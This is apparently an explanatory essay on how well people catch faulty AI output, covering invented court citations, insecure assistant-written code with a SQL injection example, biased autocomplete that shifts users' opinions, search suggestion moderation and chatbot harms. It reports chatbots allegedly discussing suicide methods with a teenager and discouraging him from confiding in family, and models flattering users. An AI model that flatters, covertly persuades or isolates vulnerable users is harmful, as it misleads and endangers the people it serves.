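A better display of sources helps only to a limited extent. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of showing sources and found that hiding them in a footer or behind a button discouraged people from exploring them. But with every design, participants opened the full text of a source less than once per round of the task on average.

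### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check AI output. They can usually find out quickly from a legal database whether a case exists, and a judge can punish them for citing an invented one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, after they filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

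The warning didn't end the problem. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In late December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a judgment, but some involve professionals. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or at small firms. Such lawyers may have no colleague to check a brief before they file it.

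A search summary can be enough to cause the mistake. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court after getting the reference from an AI answer to an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which adds that two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

The database counts only failures, so it doesn't show the value of d. If users caught 99% of the drafts containing invented cases before filing them, 2,334 failures would imply about 233,000 faulty drafts. If they caught only 20%, there would have been about 2,900. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and given how many documents courts receive, he may well be right. Still, in each case an easy check either didn't happen or didn't work.

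The number of cases also seems to be falling. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Part of the drop may be due to delays in finding cases. The database has grown by about 1,620 cases since late December, but only 1,390 of them are from 2026, so he must have added more than 200 older ones during the year. He may yet find more from recent months.

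Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If that's correct, invented cases became rarer mainly because the systems produced fewer of them, and users may be no better at rejecting the ones that remain. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. For one British tribunal decision from November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. A lawyer can expose a fabricated case by searching for its name, but a misrepresented case is real, so the lawyer has to read the judgment to find the mistake.

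## Can developers catch insecure code before they accept it?

Running a doubtful piece of code tells a developer less than looking up a doubtful case tells a lawyer, because insecure code usually runs well even though it also lets an attacker misuse the program. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the flaw, since developers mostly write them to check that a program does its job. The people harmed are the program's later users, who never saw the AI's suggestion.

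Here are an unsafe and a safe way to look up a customer in Python, where `name` is whatever a visitor typed into a search box:

```python
# Unsafe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

If the visitor types Smith, both the safe and unsafe versions find Smith. The unsafe version pastes the visitor's text into the command itself, so a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the command. The command then returns every customer whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the command. The safe version sends the text separately, so the database treats it as a name and finds no match. Testing the unsafe version with the name O'Brien would crash it because of the apostrophe, which might lead the developer to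 the problem, but only if someone thinks to try such a name.

### How often do assistants suggest insecure code?

When OpenAI introduced the first Codex model in 2021, it warned that automation bias might become harder to prevent as the models improved.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) measured how often Copilot's suggestions were insecure. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could create a security hole, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In the three database scenarios, 33 of 57 completions allowed SQL injection.

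All of those scenarios were designed to elicit insecure code, so 40% is not the rate for everyday code. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on general programming exercises that found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers. But Pearce and colleagues looked for just one weakness per scenario and counted only definite cases, so they will have missed some. Neither figure measures how much insecure code ends up in products, since no developer was there to reject it. Nor does either measure how often people make the same mistakes by themselves.

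### Two experiments, two answers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for a set of short tasks in which insecure mistakes were easy to make. Everyone could search the web, and 33 could also put questions to a Codex model in a side window. Those 33 gave less secure answers than the other 14 on four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed. On a database task much like the example above, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote a secure answer, compared with 50% of those without it. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant were, on average, more confident than the others that their answers were secure.

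One participant asked for code to sign a message and got an insecure answer that also lacked an import statement, so it wouldn't run. The participant used the error messages to find the missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. The participant had been careful, but the security flaw produced no error message.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this account suggests. The paper's text reports that 36% of people with the assistant left the database open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it, but its table of results puts the second figure at 21%. The group without the assistant had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. If the correct number is three, the difference between the groups would not be statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the assistant's effect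 was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Half of them got suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the code for security errors. On average, the students with the assistant made fewer severe errors per line than those without it. The evidence that their error rate was at most 10% higher was statistically significant for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

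In the code of the students who had the assistant, 63% of the errors were in lines they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted, so removing every bad suggestion would have left most of the errors in place. Determining which source was more error-prone would also require knowing how much code each contributed.

The rate per line leaves out the total number of severe errors, which was 451 for the students with the assistant and 290 for the others. Severe errors per function were about equal, at 2.21 and 2.09, but the students with the assistant got 204 functions to compile, while the others got 139. The assistant increased the amount of working code (N in the formula) but barely changed how often people made mistakes (p).

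### Why the two experiments differ

The programming language probably explains part of the difference in results. Perry and colleagues also got mixed results on their one C task. Students writing C alone made more than two severe errors per function, so even a poor assistant could do little to make the code worse. In Python and JavaScript, a person working alone could do well by finding a good library or reading its documentation. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched the web less. If so, some of the damage came from the assistant replacing those searches, and an assistant will look worse when it replaces a careful search than when it replaces guesswork.

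The experiments also measured different things. Perry and colleagues judged whether a whole answer was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted errors per line and tested whether the assistant raised that rate by more than 10%. Sandoval and colleagues also used a less powerful model and gave their students two weeks and a set of ready-made tests. Both samples were small, so chance could also explain some of the difference in results.

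### Do professionals do better?

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports a newer experiment with professionals and a newer assistant. Each of 44 freelance developers completed two tasks in Java, one with Copilot and one without. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one used OAuth, which lets an app read someone's Gmail without learning their password. The researchers told every participant that the code would be evaluated for security.

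Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. No program checked that the name on the certificate matched the server it was trying to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have read the traffic. Nineteen of the 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one.

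Copilot did help developers get the programs working. Everyone finished the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the OAuth task working, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

| Experiment | Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Secure answers to the database task | 50% | 36% |
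| Sandoval and colleagues | Severe errors per compiling function | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Severe errors in all compiling functions | 290 | 451 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Working OAuth programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 |

Everyone in both groups failed the "fully secure" measure, so it can't show whether the assistant helped or hurt. The counts of particular faults are more informative, and they were slightly lower with Copilot, though not significantly. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot didn't add security risk in their setting, which seems right for each program. But Copilot also doubled the number of OAuth programs that worked, and all of those were insecure. This matters because a program has to work before it can leak anyone's mail. How much it matters depends on whether the developers whose programs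 didn't work would have given up or finished the next day with the same faults.

Few developers knew that anything was wrong, even when they had written the code themselves. After the tasks, participants said their solution was insecure in eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 cases with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Most of these professionals therefore didn't meet the condition that the user must notice the fault.

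Code with security weaknesses also gets into real projects. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined snippets that developers had chosen to keep in projects on GitHub, and Mousavi and colleagues report that it found weaknesses in roughly 30% of them.

Mousavi and colleagues cite a study by Owura Asare and others, who took vulnerabilities that human developers had introduced and had Copilot write the same code. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about 33% of cases. The researchers chose only cases in which a human had failed, so this result doesn't show that Copilot writes safer code than people. A fair comparison would also need cases that the humans got right.

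### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot corrected the fault. The other developer asked for a security review, got several recommendations and finished the task without acting on them.

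Mousavi and colleagues then tested this by adding a message to the 38 chat sessions they still had, asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. In the connection task, Copilot corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. In the OAuth task, it gave advice about storing secrets but never mentioned several other faults. So one sentence from the developer can remove some errors that almost nobody had noticed, and Copilot had already saved developers 12 minutes on the connection task. But a developer who gets a reassuring answer may well stop looking for faults, and the review is weaker on the harder task, where developers need it most.

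Developers who know about security can still forget to ask about it. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini. Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that wasn't mentioned in the task. One saw that the generated code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and it raised the risk of attacks that overload the server, which the engineer said he hadn't thought of.

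At least 12 of the 14 engineers did not mention security in their first prompts, though they had just spent part of an hour talking about it. The paper gives the number as 12 in one place and all 14 in another. Engineers who had trained before AI tools existed did no better than those who had always used them, though 14 people are too few to rule out a difference.

Bappy and colleagues argue that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A developer who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from, and may think about the risk while doing so. Generated code already contains that decision, and the developer has to notice that there were alternatives. This plausibly explains why capable people miss things, but every coding session used AI, so the study can't show that the same engineers would have caught more without it. The stakes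 were also low. One participant was satisfied with the result but said that in his job he wouldn't have been.

### When the editor keeps suggesting

The "next edit" features described earlier give developers even less reason to stop and think, because one press of Tab accepts each proposed change, even one in another file. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tab, Tab, Bug* that the model behind these suggestions receives the code near the cursor, files the developer recently viewed, and a record of recent edits, including edits the developer undid.

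Code that a developer has undone can reappear in later suggestions, because the model uses a record of past edits to predict what the developer wants. In one test, a simulated developer typed a password into the code and then undid it, which removed it from the file but not from the record. The researchers tried ten such cases in each of four editors, and the next suggestions brought the password back in 90% of them.

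Across all 12 kinds of risk that Lyu and colleagues tested, the four editors gave insecure results 78% of the time. As with Pearce and colleagues' scenarios, the researchers built these cases to provoke faults, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. In a separate test, the researchers simulated developers' acceptance of edits, with no real developers taking part. The paper reports that developers accepted 69% of insecure edits after a run of good ones, but this figure reflects how often the model produced a bad edit at that point and doesn't measure human vigilance.

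The same paper includes a survey of people's behaviour, with 269 usable responses. About 81% said they had noticed insecure suggestions. When asked how they verify code, 57.2% said they mainly check whether its logic works, 14.9% rely on standard tests and 12.3% check its security. The question seems to have asked for one main method, so some who gave other answers may also check security. Still, about a third of the respondents worked in security, so 12.3% is lower than one would expect.

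A developer who checks only the logic will keep the unsafe database query every time. For faults like this, d is close to zero, even if the developer rejects two-thirds of all suggestions.

### Code that belongs to someone else

Even an expert who reads every line cannot detect some faults. A code model can reproduce a passage from a project in its training data, and the project's licence may set conditions on reuse. Some licences only require credit to the original programmer, but others require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release the program's source code on the same terms. A copied function can be correct, secure and well written, and nothing in the text shows where it came from, so the developer has no reason to discard it.

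Such copying seems to be rare. OpenAI reported in 2021 that fewer than 0.1% of generated passages appeared to match the training data, and that the matches were expressions many programmers had used. At a rate of 0.1%, a company whose developers accept 10,000 suggestions a week would still take in about ten matches, and its developers would have to check all 10,000 suggestions against existing code to find them.

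A matching filter compares each suggestion, usually with some surrounding code, against an index of public code. This takes little computing power. If the filter finds a match, it can hide the suggestion or show it with a link to the original and its licence. GitHub offers both options for Copilot. Showing the suggestion with its source leaves the choice with the developer and provides the information needed to make it. It also keeps useful suggestions whose licences the company accepts, which would be lost if the filter hid every match.

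A filter that looks for the same text may miss a copy with different variable names, or one that the model has translated into another programming language. It can't find code that isn't in its index, and the project it links to may itself have copied the passage and attached the wrong licence. But for near-exact copies of public code, the provider can prevent harm with far less effort than anyone else.

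Insecure code is harder to filter, because the fault often depends on what the rest of the program does. Pearce and colleagues relied largely on a scanner, but Sandoval and colleagues found that such tools raised too many false alarms and missed too many errors for their purposes. Mousavi and colleagues knew of no automated tool for the OAuth faults. The Sandoval and Mousavi groups both read the code by hand.

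### When the agent acts first

So far, the developer has always been able to see the code before anything happened. A coding agent may run its code before the developer looks at it. It also writes whole files and downloads other people's software, so the developer has much more to review.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes 400 web applications built without human input by two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Andročec wrote 100 specifications, and each agent built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements, such as protection against SQL injection. Each application typically took about three minutes to build.

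Automatic scanners reported an average of about 20 problems per application without the extra paragraph and 13.5 with it, and both agents improved by about a third. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. Adding the paragraph takes almost no effort and requires no vigilance afterwards, so it is more likely to work than asking developers to read more carefully. A provider could also build it into the agent.

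But the security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that each application used directly, from about three to more than six. Serious warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages served no purpose. Of the 46 specifications for Node.js, a popular platform, 20 described applications with no user accounts. Yet 95% of the applications compared from that group included software for logins or sessions when the security paragraph was present, up from 45% without it. The agents had apparently treated the requirements as a list of features to build.

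A developer who read every line the agent wrote would not find these flaws, because the flaws were in other software that the chosen packages depended on. Choosing different packages might avoid most of them. Twelve of the Node.js applications used alternatives that did the same jobs without that extra software, and none had serious package warnings. The 67 that used at least one of the riskier packages averaged 5.1 serious warnings each. Andročec made this comparison after seeing the results, and 11 of the 12 applications came from Claude Code, so the effect of choosing different packages still needs a proper test.

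The scanner findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and about half came from a scan that mostly detects missing protective settings. The applications were scanned before anyone reviewed them, so the experiment doesn't show which problems a developer would have caught. It also didn't include human-written applications for comparison.

Packages also affect when review needs to happen, because some run a script during installation. If an agent installs a malicious package, the script can do harm on the developer's computer before the developer has a finished application to review, and deleting the application afterwards won't undo the harm.

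Many agents therefore ask the user's permission before they install something or run a risky command. The user can then decide before any harm occurs, but this only helps if they read the request. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said they only skimmed suggested edits or rarely scrutinized them, and 37.9% accepted code without review to avoid typing something long or complex. The survey covered edits that developers can see in full, not requests to install a package. Those requests show little more than the package's name, so quick approval seems at least as likely.

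Suppose an agent makes 50 requests in an afternoon and one of them is dangerous. A developer who reads one request in five has a 20% chance of reading the dangerous one. If they would recognize the danger half the time, they have a 10% chance of rejecting it. Reading all 50 would raise that chance to 50%, but the other 49 requests would be harmless, and most people would stop reading every request after a few such afternoons.

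Some of the engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had found another method themselves, restricting in advance what the agent was allowed to do. An agent with no access to the customer database cannot damage it, whether or not anyone reads the agent's requests.

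## Can output do harm before the user rejects it?

A sentence can't run commands as a coding agent can, but a user has to read it to reject it, and reading it may be enough to change the user's opinion or upset them. Both effects are part of G, the harm done before the user decides whether to reject the output.

Researchers know more about changed opinions than about distress, partly because they can show volunteers a one-sided argument with a clear conscience.

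### Do ignored suggestions change people's minds?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. With some participants, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and with others that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

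In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. About one person in four accepted no suggestions.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments on the opinions of people like these. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran them with 2,582 participants in total and published the results in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another got suggestions of about 24 words each from an assistant set up to favour testing. A third group read a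 list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The average would shift about that much if half of them moved one point, for instance from "not sure" towards yes. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

Roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its biased output, but their opinions shifted too.

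People chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start. The most likely difference is that they disagreed with the assistant more, because in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If so, they started out further from the assistant's position than average, and comparing them with the whole control group understates how far they moved.

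In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the starting opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group didn't.

Some participants got a warning before they started that the assistant was biased, and others learned of the bias straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. A warning can help a user decide what to do with a suggestion, but the user has already read the suggestion by the time they decide.

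Most participants didn't notice a problem. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of the people who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it noticed that it was one-sided.

Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing. The second experiment's earlier survey came weeks before the task, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts for weeks. Dolan reports that it is unclear whether the shift persists or whether repeated use would add to it. Naaman told Science News that swinging an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For an AI assistant to swing one, the shift would have to last until polling day and change how people vote, and the assistant would have to keep arguing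 for one side, as the researchers had made theirs do.

### How a rejected sentence steers the next one

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this might happen. They gave 19 people a similar assistant, then replayed each writing session and asked what the person had been thinking at each step. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures don't independently confirm its results.

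Writers normally pause to work out what to say next. The assistant fills that pause with a finished sentence, and the writer starts judging the sentence instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. A writer who rejects the sentence has still spent the pause thinking about the assistant's topic, and may go on to write about it. One participant disliked the cheerful suggestions so much that they began arguing against them. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

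Reading the suggestions also took time. They were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds in an average session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that if people had paused only as much as they do when writing alone, suggestions would have appeared for only 72 seconds, so people probably spent at least 37 seconds judging them. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

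In the logs, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. If 20% of people would have mentioned addiction without seeing a suggestion about it, for example, that increase would bring the share to about 29%.

Some of this link probably runs the other way, because someone who has already started writing about addiction will get suggestions that continue on that topic. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The random assignment gives firmer evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections. But that text includes the suggestions they accepted, so the case that rejected suggestions also influence people rests mainly on the interviews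 and on Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants who accepted no suggestions.

A person can also reject a suggestion and keep part of it. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) watched 14 amateur writers review films and found that they used parts of suggestions even when they disagreed with the whole. Something similar may happen with simpler judgements. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time, but interacting with the AI still made people more biased. They switched in the other third of cases, so the rejected answers may not have caused the increase in bias.

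One writer interviewed for *Reactive Writers* denied being influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Providers make the same argument, but it leaves out the ideas the writer had already read. The writers decided which suggestions to accept only after seeing them, and they had no control over which ones appeared.

### Is a changed opinion a harm?

People often change their minds after reading a newspaper or talking to a friend, and we don't usually call that harm. If the assistant's view is correct, moving half a point towards it is an improvement. Some suggestions also raised real problems that writers hadn't thought of, and one participant was glad of the help.

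But people who open a newspaper's opinion page know that someone is trying to persuade them. The writers only wanted help with a sentence, and most didn't notice that the help was one-sided. Even knowing about the bias didn't protect them, so better labelling may not be enough.

An individual user is also badly placed to detect the bias. Suppose an assistant offers six sentences about fracking, all true and all against it. The user could check each one and find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when someone compares hundreds of suggestions across many users. The provider can do that far more easily than a person writing one essay. Under the cheapest-avoider test, testing for bias is therefore mostly the provider's job, even if the user decides whether to use a particular sentence.

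Users can still protect themselves by acting before they see a suggestion. Naaman says he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. People can also switch the suggestions off. One participant in *Reactive Writers* typed quickly to avoid leaving pauses for the assistant to fill. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues recommend that designers show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and move new ideas to a sidebar. Users could then decide when to look at new ideas as well as whether to use them.

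### Searches that people had not planned

Search engines have had a similar problem for much longer. *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Jhaver, 2026) explains that autocomplete suggests ways to finish a query and updates them as the user types. The suggestions are based mainly on what other people have often searched for. Autocomplete saves typing and helps with spelling, but it can also show someone doing homework other people's angry, sexual or conspiracy-related searches.

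*On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2013 UN Women campaign that displayed real search engine suggestions, including one that completed "women shouldn't" with "have rights". *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) describes the suggestion "Did the holocaust happen". Anyone who selected it got a link to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront as the top result.

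A searcher sees the suggestion before making any decision, so any offence or distress it causes is part of G. To reach Stormfront, the searcher must then select the suggestion and open the link. The damage done there is harm from use, which the searcher can prevent by ignoring the suggestion. But the suggestion may make an absurd question look like one that ordinary people ask. Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) warn in *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* that suggestions can reinforce stereotypes and false beliefs.

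One change at Google gives a rough idea of how many people follow such suggestions. In 2016, the company removed "are Jews evil" from autocomplete. Hiemstra cites an analysis by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who found about 10% fewer such searches in the 12 months after the removal than in the 12 months before. If the removal caused the whole drop, about one in ten of the earlier searches had come from the suggestion, and people would have made the rest anyway. Comparing two years can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the news, but a tenth is a believable figure.

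Suggestions can also reinforce themselves. When a user selects a shocking suggestion out of disbelief, the engine may count the resulting search as evidence that people want the suggestion. Hiemstra calls this a destructive feedback loop. The engine may never register the suggestion as a mistake, however many people are appalled by it.

### What search companies changed

Search companies filter out bad suggestions rather than rely on users to ignore them. Google says that its systems try to recognize violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous predictions and stop them from appearing. Staff remove those that get through, along with closely related variations. 9to5Google quotes the company's guiding principle that autocomplete "should not shock users with unexpected or unwanted predictions". Users are shocked as soon as they see such a prediction, so only a filter that works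 before display can satisfy that principle.

Users can report bad suggestions, and Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft say that reports usually lead to quick removal. But someone has to see a suggestion before reporting it, and users tend to report the most obvious cases. Search companies therefore prefer to find problems before users do, and may hire teams to probe the engine for them.

These filters can work well. *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the image-sharing site's system cut unsafe search suggestions by 90%. The system also looks at what else people searched for in the same session, because individual words can mislead. "Nude lipstick" is harmless, for example, and "wake and bake" is about marijuana. Starting from 20 searches about drugs, the system found 15,670 more, over 99% of which were in fact about drugs.

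Google's filter still left many unpleasant suggestions in late 2023. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) tested the beginnings of questions, such as "Why are millennials so", for 146 social groups. Google offered no suggestions for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation, and none for 23 of the 47 nationalities. In most categories, more than half of the suggestions that completed the question about the group were negative. Those for millennials included "lonely" and "difficult to work with". People rarely use this wording to ask about good qualities, so the results don't represent Google's suggestions in general.

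When Google suppresses every suggestion about gay people, it also hides the harmless ones. But a person can still type the whole question and get an answer, so a wrongly hidden suggestion only means a few more keystrokes. If a chatbot filter wrongly blocks an answer about queer theory, the user gets no answer. The case for strict filtering is therefore much stronger for search suggestions than for chatbot replies, even if both filters make the same number of mistakes.

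### A single glimpse and repeated exposure

Some suggestions hurt particular people. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "what is it like to lose a child". Most searchers would ignore it, but a bereaved parent might keep thinking about it for the rest of the day. The provider can't easily tell who is bereaved, and the parent can't know the suggestion will appear, so the only reliable way to prevent this kind of harm is to remove the suggestion for everyone.

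Children also see material they haven't asked for. Nicolaci da Costa's *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* reports that in 2025 the campaign group Global Witness posed as 13-year-olds to set up seven TikTok accounts in the UK, using factory-reset phones with no search history. The BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* describes four accounts created in late July and early August. The researchers had switched on the app's restricted mode and searched for nothing, but TikTok still recommended sexual search terms. Those terms led to sexual videos, including pornography that people had hidden inside innocent clips to get past moderation.

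Global Witness had reported the same problem earlier that year, and TikTok had said it had taken immediate action. After the second test, the company said it had removed videos and improved its search suggestions. Seven accounts are enough to show that this happens but not how often, and nobody measured whether any child was distressed. A child could have ignored the suggestions, but relying on a 13-year-old to do so assumes that the child won't be curious, and such suggestions work by appealing to curiosity.

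The evidence of lasting psychological injury comes mainly from people who see terrible material repeatedly. Content moderators review what users post and decide what to remove, which can mean watching killings and child abuse for hours each day. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the work had caused their illnesses.

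A moderator's job is to discard bad material. Moderators recognize it, want to remove it and can do so easily. If the work does make them ill, being good at rejecting the material doesn't protect them from it.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of PTSD after repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events, but exposure through screens and pictures counts only if it is part of a person's work. Someone who sees one gruesome AI image at home may be badly upset, but wouldn't normally meet this criterion.

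The formula is too simple because it multiplies G by the number of harmful outputs, which assumes that the thousandth picture does as much damage as the first. The harm may build up until a person breaks down, or people may get used to mild material and mind it less. A single value of G therefore suits a user who occasionally sees a nasty picture better than a moderator who sees hundreds a week.

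When pictures appear only occasionally, a provider can blur each one and say what it shows, so the user can decide whether to look. Chien and colleagues' adjustable filter did something similar for offensive text, and anyone who didn't want to look could refuse without penalty.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

The most serious claims about exposure concern long conversations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot over several months and that it had engaged in sexual conversations with him. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot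 had caused the boy's death.

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and harm the user in another.

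Individual cases, such as a lawsuit about one death, can't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse. Many people in distress talk to chatbots. Some would have harmed themselves anyway, and others may have got help because a chatbot urged them to. Estimating the overall effect would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use one.

The cases show a weakness in relying on users to discard harmful replies. Someone in a crisis may be unable to judge whether a reply is dangerous, and may agree with it because it matches what they already feel. The provider can't always tell either, but before the person reads the next reply, it can test how the system responds to such messages, interrupt a conversation or stop offering the product to children.

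### Why would someone keep what hurts them?

A user can discard a bad search suggestion and lose nothing. But someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for months may feel that rejecting what it says is like quarrelling with a friend, and that closing the account is like losing one. The harmful replies may also be the ones that feel kindest. For example, "Nobody understands you as I do" could comfort a lonely teenager while making them less likely to talk to their parents.

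Harm may also build up over many replies, with no single one to reject. A hundred affectionate messages from a chatbot could each be harmless but together replace a person's friends. To prevent this, the person would have to stop using the chatbot, which is hardest for someone who depends on it.

Evidence on flattery gives this account some support. According to The Transmitter, a study published in Science in March 2026 tested 11 AI models and found that they affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering replies more, were more likely to come back to them, and often called the flattering models "objective" or "honest". This suggests that people may prefer a reply because of the same quality that makes it bad for them, although the study wasn't about attachment to companion chatbots. A provider that measures its success by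 how often people return could then mistake this harm for user satisfaction.

### Looking away and switching off

American courts have argued for decades about whether being able to look away is enough protection. In 1968, Paul Cohen wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a Los Angeles courthouse, and a court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction 5–4 in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Justice Harlan wrote that people in the courthouse could protect themselves from further offence "simply by averting their eyes". If the state could ban any speech that upset a passer-by, the most easily offended people would decide what everyone else could say.

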